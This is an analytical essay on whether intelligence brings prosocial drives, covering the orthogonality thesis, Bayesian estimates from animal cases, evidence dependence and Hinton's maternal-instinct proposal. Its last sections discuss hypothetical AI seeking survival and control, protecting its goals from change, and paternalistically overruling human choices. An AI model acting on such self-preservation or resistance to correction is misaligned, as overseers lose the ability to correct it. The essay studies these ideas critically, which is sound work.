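One sound counterexample also refutes the claim that every intelligent mind has prosocial drives. Such a case is harder to establish, because an animal may fail to help only because it lacks the opportunity, as octopuses might. A better candidate is a person who plans well and seems to feel no concern for anyone, although that person's concern could just be very weak. Shared ancestry can even make a counterexample more informative. If one of two equally intelligent brothers is kind and the other is indifferent to everyone, then intelligence and everything else they share do not guarantee kindness.

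Such counterexamples don't refute the coupling claim because it describes a tendency. But a tendency can mean that most intelligent minds are prosocial or that intelligence makes minds more prosocial, and either can be true without the other. For example, smoking causes lung cancer, but most smokers never get it. Conversely, if every company trained its machines to be considerate, most intelligent machines might be considerate because of their training rather than their intelligence.

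### What the orthogonality thesis leaves open

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis claims that a vast number of combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so one example of an intelligent but callous mind would prove only a small part of it. Bostrom relies instead on the general point that a search for good plans can serve any goal. A hundred species of clever, kind animals would not be evidence against the thesis, because it allows intelligent minds to have kind goals.

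For the same reason, the thesis can't show that the machines people build will be unkind. In a footnote, Bostrom adds that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent some chosen goal would be easy in practice. He also denies that the thesis makes particular agents unpredictable, and describes three ways to predict their goals:

- If the designers are competent enough to give the agent a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict the goal from what they want.
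- If they copy a human brain in fine detail, the copy may inherit the person's motives, though copying or later enhancement could corrupt them.
- Whatever an agent's final goals are, we can predict some of its intermediate ones, because things such as staying in existence help with almost any goal.

Evidence from animals and humans bears most directly on the copied brain, which would have much the same structure as the brains in the sample. This evidence is much less relevant to the designers' skill, and the argument about intermediate goals doesn't depend on a sample of animals.

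Bostrom goes beyond the thesis when he writes that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. Language models have made this engineering claim less obvious than it was in 2012. Developers now give models a considerate manner largely by training them on human text, while giving a language model one simple goal that it pursues above everything else might be quite difficult. However, a considerate manner may not amount to humanlike values.

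### The problem of weighting possible minds

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky warned against saying that all possible minds do something, or that none do. He called the set of possible minds the design space of minds-in-general, and considered those that a trillion bits or fewer can specify. A claim that they all share some property has about two to the power of a trillion chances to be false, and a claim that at least one of them has the property gets just as many chances to be true.

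A generalization about minds can hold however many possible minds there are, if it follows from what minds are. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. This holds for every mind that is a program, because it follows from what programs are. If kindness followed from intelligence in the same way, the number of possible minds would be no objection. Yudkowsky's warning applies to people who generalize without such a reason, including anyone who generalizes from a list of animals.

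His argument also doesn't establish what share of possible minds are kind. A claim about how common something is in a population is a *distributional claim*, and it needs a rule for weighting the population's members. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, treats every mind as a piece of software and proves that there are infinitely many. Suppose infinitely many of them are kind and infinitely many are not. If we list them alternately, half of any long stretch of the list is kind. If we list one kind mind after every nine unkind ones, a tenth is kind. Both lists contain every mind exactly once, so the minds alone don't determine the share.

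If we limit programs to a trillion bits, the number of minds is finite, and we could give every trillion-bit string the same weight. Suppose the computer ignores any bits after the end of a program. A mind whose program is 100 bits shorter than another's then leaves 100 more bits free to vary, so it appears in 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times as many strings. The share of minds that care about others therefore depends on the programming language we use to describe them. If concern for others takes 100 extra bits to write, nearly all minds lack it. In a language with a built-in instruction for concern, indifference might take the extra bits, and nearly all minds would be kind.

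A forecast about AI should weight possible minds by how likely people are to build them. In the LessWrong discussion of MinibearRex's *The Design Space of Minds in General* (2012), a commenter distinguishes all possible AIs from those that people could invent in the near future. Developers don't pick programs at random, so kind minds could be common among the machines people build even if they occupy a tiny part of design space. Similarly, almost every page in an English library is readable English, though hardly any random string of a thousand letters is, because people wrote the pages to be read.

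The animals on Earth can't show whether kind minds are common or rare among possible minds, and the size of the design space can't show that they are rare. Someone who argues that kindness is unlikely because it occupies a tiny part of that space has to explain who is trying to build kind minds and how well they can do it. Someone who expects most machines to be kind has to specify which machines they mean and how to count them, since a million copies of one model could count as one mind or as a million.

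### A calculation with unanimous cases

Suppose that somebody has settled on a population and a weighting. Let q be the share of its intelligent minds that have prosocial drives. Before looking, we treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. We then draw n minds at random, and all of them turn out to have prosocial drives. The probability of this is qⁿ, so by Bayes's theorem the new probability density for q is

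(n + 1)qⁿ

The expected value of q is then (n + 1)/(n + 2), a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. The probability that q exceeds 0.05^(1/(n + 1)) is 95 per cent.

| Independent cases, all prosocial | Expected share | 95% lower bound | Probability that q is over one half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.94 | Almost 1 |

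Someone listing helpful species might reach fifty, but complex cognition may have evolved separately in only six groups. If about half the variation in prosociality lay between biospheres, those six origins would provide about as much evidence as two independent cases. Going from fifty cases to two lowers the expected share from 0.98 to 0.75 and the lower bound from 0.94 to 0.37, so dependence reduces certainty more than it reduces the best estimate.

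Several of the table's assumptions favor the coupling claim. One is that all six groups are prosocial, which may not be true. If we count octopuses as an exception, five of the six are prosocial, and the expected share falls to 6/8, or 0.75, with a lower bound of 0.48.

The prior also matters when there are few cases. A sceptic might expect only one intelligent mind in ten to be prosocial, and hold this view as firmly as if she had started from the uniform prior and then met eight indifferent minds. If every mind she then observes is prosocial, she expects a share of 0.25 after two cases, 0.44 after six, and 0.85 after fifty. Two independent cases would leave her far from someone who started with the uniform prior, though neither would be reasoning badly, while fifty would bring them fairly close.

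The uniform prior gives every exact value of q, including 1, a probability of zero, so no number of cases can establish a strict law under it. If we instead give the law a prior probability of one half and spread the other half evenly over the possible values of q, the odds in favour of the law are 3 to 1 after two unanimous cases and 51 to 1 after fifty. One sound exception would still reduce those odds to zero.

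### Why n_e is only a stand-in for n

Replacing n in these formulas with n_e for the known intelligent animals gives a rough idea of the effect of dependence, but the resulting formulas are not theorems. This n_e describes only the precision of an average, so different patterns of dependence can give the same n_e while supporting different conclusions about q.

Two scenarios for fifty species, all prosocial, give the same n_e but different expected shares. In the first, the species form two separate groups of twenty-five, and every species has copied its group's ancestor. There are then exactly two independent cases, and the expected share of 0.75 is correct. In the second, there is a 49 per cent chance that all fifty copied a single ancestor and a 51 per cent chance that all fifty are independent. Every pair of species then has a correlation of 0.49, and the formula for equally correlated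 cases again gives an n_e of 2, but the expected share is only 0.68 and the lower bound is 0.23.

The difference arises because all fifty species agree. Under the uniform prior, fifty independent species would all be prosocial only one time in 51, while fifty copies of one ancestor would all be prosocial half the time. Complete agreement therefore raises the probability of copying from 49 to 96 per cent, which is some reason to trust the cases less.

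Even if the cases depend on one another in the right way, the result applies only to the population they came from. Drawing fifty white balls from one urn doesn't show what another contains. Earth's intelligent animals may be a fair sample of the lineages that become intelligent on this planet, though humans are a doubtful part of that sample, because only a species able to ask the question could have included itself. If the *target population* (the set of minds a conclusion is about) consists of machines with no evolutionary history, there are no random draws from it. The top row of the table then applies, and its expected share of 0.50 comes entirely from the prior. Adding more animals would not improve that estimate, though a causal theory that met the conditions for transportability could.

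### When more varied evidence is stronger

The *variety-of-evidence thesis* is that, other things being equal, more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. This is the intuition behind preferring evidence from a crow, an elephant and an ape to evidence from three apes. In 2002 the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann published a model in which the thesis sometimes fails, and *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* (Claveau, 2013) examines why.

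In the model, sources report on whether a hypothesis is true. A reliable source always reports correctly. An unreliable one gives a positive report with some fixed probability, whether or not the hypothesis is true. The sources are varied if they don't have the same reasons for being unreliable.

Suppose the hypothesis has a prior probability of 0.5, a source has a 0.2 chance of being reliable, and an unreliable source gives a positive report 0.2 of the time. If the hypothesis is true, the chance of a positive report is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.36. If it is false, only an unreliable source can give one, so the chance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. One positive report therefore raises the probability of the hypothesis to 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. The effect of a second positive report depends on where it comes from.

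| Evidence | Probability of the hypothesis |
|---|---|
| One positive report | 0.69 |
| A second report from an independent source | 0.84 |
| A second report from the same source, which answers at random if unreliable | 0.88 |
| A second report from the same source, which has a fixed bias if unreliable | 0.69 |

Consulting the same source again can be more informative than consulting a new one. In Bovens and Hartmann's model, an unreliable source answers at random each time, so two matching answers from one source suggest that it is reliable.

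Claveau objects that unreliable sources in science seldom behave like this. In 2011 the OPERA experiment appeared to show neutrinos travelling faster than light. If the apparatus had a hidden fault, repeating the experiment would have reproduced the error. The ICARUS experiment used the same beam but a different detector, so it could reveal a fault in OPERA's detector but not one in the beam. When Claveau models unreliability as a fixed bias, a second report from the same source adds nothing, and an independent source is always better.

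One of his examples of such a bias is the use of animals as stand-ins for humans in drug tests. If the animals have a biological mechanism that humans lack, the results will mislead however often researchers repeat the test. The inference from animals to machines has the same form. It treats each intelligent species as evidence about whether intelligence brings prosocial drives in minds generally. If helping comes from descent through parents and offspring, all of this evidence has the same fixed bias, and finding prosocial behavior even in octopuses would not remove it.

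Comparing species can still rule out explanations that apply to only some of them. A long childhood can't explain helping in an animal without one, and circuits shared by vertebrates can't explain it in an insect. The usefulness of adding a species therefore depends on which alternative explanation it excludes, rather than on how different it looks. Menon argues in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that lines of evidence can rely on different materials, assumptions or theories without being independent in the way an argument from their agreement requires. For example, crow and ape brains have very different layouts, but the two animals' social motives may still have a common origin.

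The thesis becomes less secure when independence is a matter of degree, as it is among species. Claveau extended his model and found that a little more independence can lower confirmation. This happened only when the initial trust in each source was below 0.18, and only in about 2 per cent of the range of values he considered. These exceptions disappear under another measure of partial independence. But Claveau and Grenier later found failures at every level of trust, and concluded that the thesis is at best an "exception-prone rule of thumb".

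These exceptions are no reason to prefer three apes to an ape, an elephant and a crow. Repetition is still worthless when every source shares a bias completely, which is the case that most resembles the animal evidence.

### Common causes and correlated witnesses

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach explained how correlated evidence can still be useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020), his principle is that if two events are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause and are independent once we account for it.

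Sober and Barrett (1992), in *Conjunctive forks and temporally asymmetric inference*, discuss Reichenbach's example of two actors who each have an upset stomach about one day in a hundred. If they fell ill independently, both would be ill one day in 10,000. But when one is ill, the other nearly always is too, because they share their meals. The state of the food *screens off* one illness from the other, meaning that once we know whether a day's food was tainted, learning that one actor is ill doesn't help us predict whether the other is.

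The two illnesses are excellent evidence about whether the food was tainted, and they are correlated because both depend on the answer. Two trial witnesses can be correlated in the same harmless way, because both saw the crime. *When Are Two Witnesses Better Than One?* (Atkinson and Peijnenburg, 2017) shows that if the crime screens off two testimonies from each other, the pair raises the probability of guilt more than either could alone. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, so partly dependent witnesses can also be better than one.

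Dependence between witnesses weakens their combined testimony when they share something besides the event they saw, such as a conversation before the trial. Sober and Barrett describe two general situations in which a common cause fails to screen off its effects from one another, and both occur among animals.

- There may be a second common cause. If intelligence promotes helping, that could explain why apes and elephants both help, but inherited social circuits could contribute too. The two species would then remain correlated even if we knew what intelligence does.
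- The common cause may be remote, with a more recent one in between. Chimpanzees and bonobos both descend from the first mammals, but knowing what those mammals were like wouldn't make the two apes independent, because they also share an ancestor that lived only a million or two years ago.

Some correlations have no common cause. Bread prices in Britain and sea levels in Venice both rose over about two centuries, and Sober uses them as a counterexample to Reichenbach's principle. If brain size and group size both increased in a lineage over ten million years, they would also be correlated, even if neither had affected the other and nothing had affected both.

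A simple test covers all these situations. Let h be the hypothesis, e₁ the result already known and e₂ a new one. The new result adds support if

P(e₂ | h, e₁) > P(e₂ | not h, e₁)

A new result supports a hypothesis only if, given what we already know, the result is more likely if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose the hypothesis is that intelligence promotes helping, and we already know that chimpanzees help one another. With made-up figures, the probability of finding that bonobos do too might be 0.95 if the hypothesis is true and 0.90 if it is false, since bonobos inherited so much from the same ancestor. The finding would multiply the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 1.06. For finding helping in an intelligent animal without vertebrate social circuits or parental care, the probabilities might be 0.8 and 0.2, which would multiply the odds by four. It would take about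 26 findings like the bonobo one to do the same, and more in reality, because each further relative would be less surprising than the last.

Evidence from animals also supports conclusions about machines less strongly than it supports conclusions about intelligence in general. Sober and Barrett prove that when a common cause screens off its two effects from each other, one effect provides on average at least as much information about the cause as about the other effect. The mathematics applies to any three things related in this way. Suppose that animals bear on machines only through a general fact about what intelligence does, and that the animal evidence raises the probability of this fact from 0.5 to 0.8. If a given machine has a 0.9 chance of being prosocial when the fact holds and a 0.5 chance when it doesn't, the probability that the machine is prosocial rises from 0.70 to 0.82, a gain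 of 0.12 compared with 0.30 for the general fact.

### Hinton's mother and baby

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton proposed that developers give AI systems maternal instincts (Rogelberg 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*). He said a mother controlled by her baby is "the only model we have" of a more intelligent being controlled by a less intelligent one. He expects AI systems to seek survival and more control, and hopes that systems that care about people as a mother cares about her baby would want to protect them.

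A mother who gets up at three in the morning because her baby is crying shows that a more intelligent being can put a less intelligent one first. An existence proof needs only one example, so it doesn't matter that all mammalian mothers inherited much of their care from one ancestor. TechCentral.ie criticizes the mother metaphor as sexist, partly because it assumes that care is feminine, but the possibility doesn't depend on the carer's sex or on close kinship with the child. Marmoset fathers carry their infants, and people adopt children who are not their kin.

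The example of a mother and her baby proves that a more intelligent being can care for a less intelligent one, more than it proves that the less intelligent one can be in control. A baby's cries influence its mother, but she decides what it eats, where it sleeps and whether it has an injection it would refuse. A machine that treated people this way might keep them safe while overruling most of their choices. The gap in intelligence also closes as a child grows up, whereas Hinton's machines would presumably stay far ahead of us.

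The example doesn't support the idea that intelligence causes care, and Hinton doesn't use it that way. He wants developers to build the instinct in, which would be unnecessary if it came with intelligence. They would need to produce it without natural selection, and according to Entrepreneur, Hinton said he did not know how to do this technically. Since animals sometimes care for the wrong young, a designer would have to specify the instinct's target as well as its strength.

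Hinton also makes a distributional claim about superintelligent AI mothers, that "most of them won't want to get rid of the maternal instinct" because they won't want people to die. The claim assumes that these machines already care and concerns whether their care would last. Real mothers provide almost no evidence about this, however many species we include, because no animal can inspect its own instincts and delete one. Some mothers abandon or kill their young, which shows that maternal care can fail, but not what a mother would do if she could rewrite her own motives.

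Bostrom gives a better reason to expect the instinct to last. An agent is more likely to achieve its present final goals if it still has them later, so it has a reason to protect them from change. He allows exceptions, such as when part of a goal takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever affect what the agent does, in which case the agent might drop that part. The argument doesn't rely on any sample of animals, so their shared ancestry can't weaken it. But it applies to every final goal, so a machine that wanted only to count grains of sand would have the same reason to resist being given a maternal instinct.
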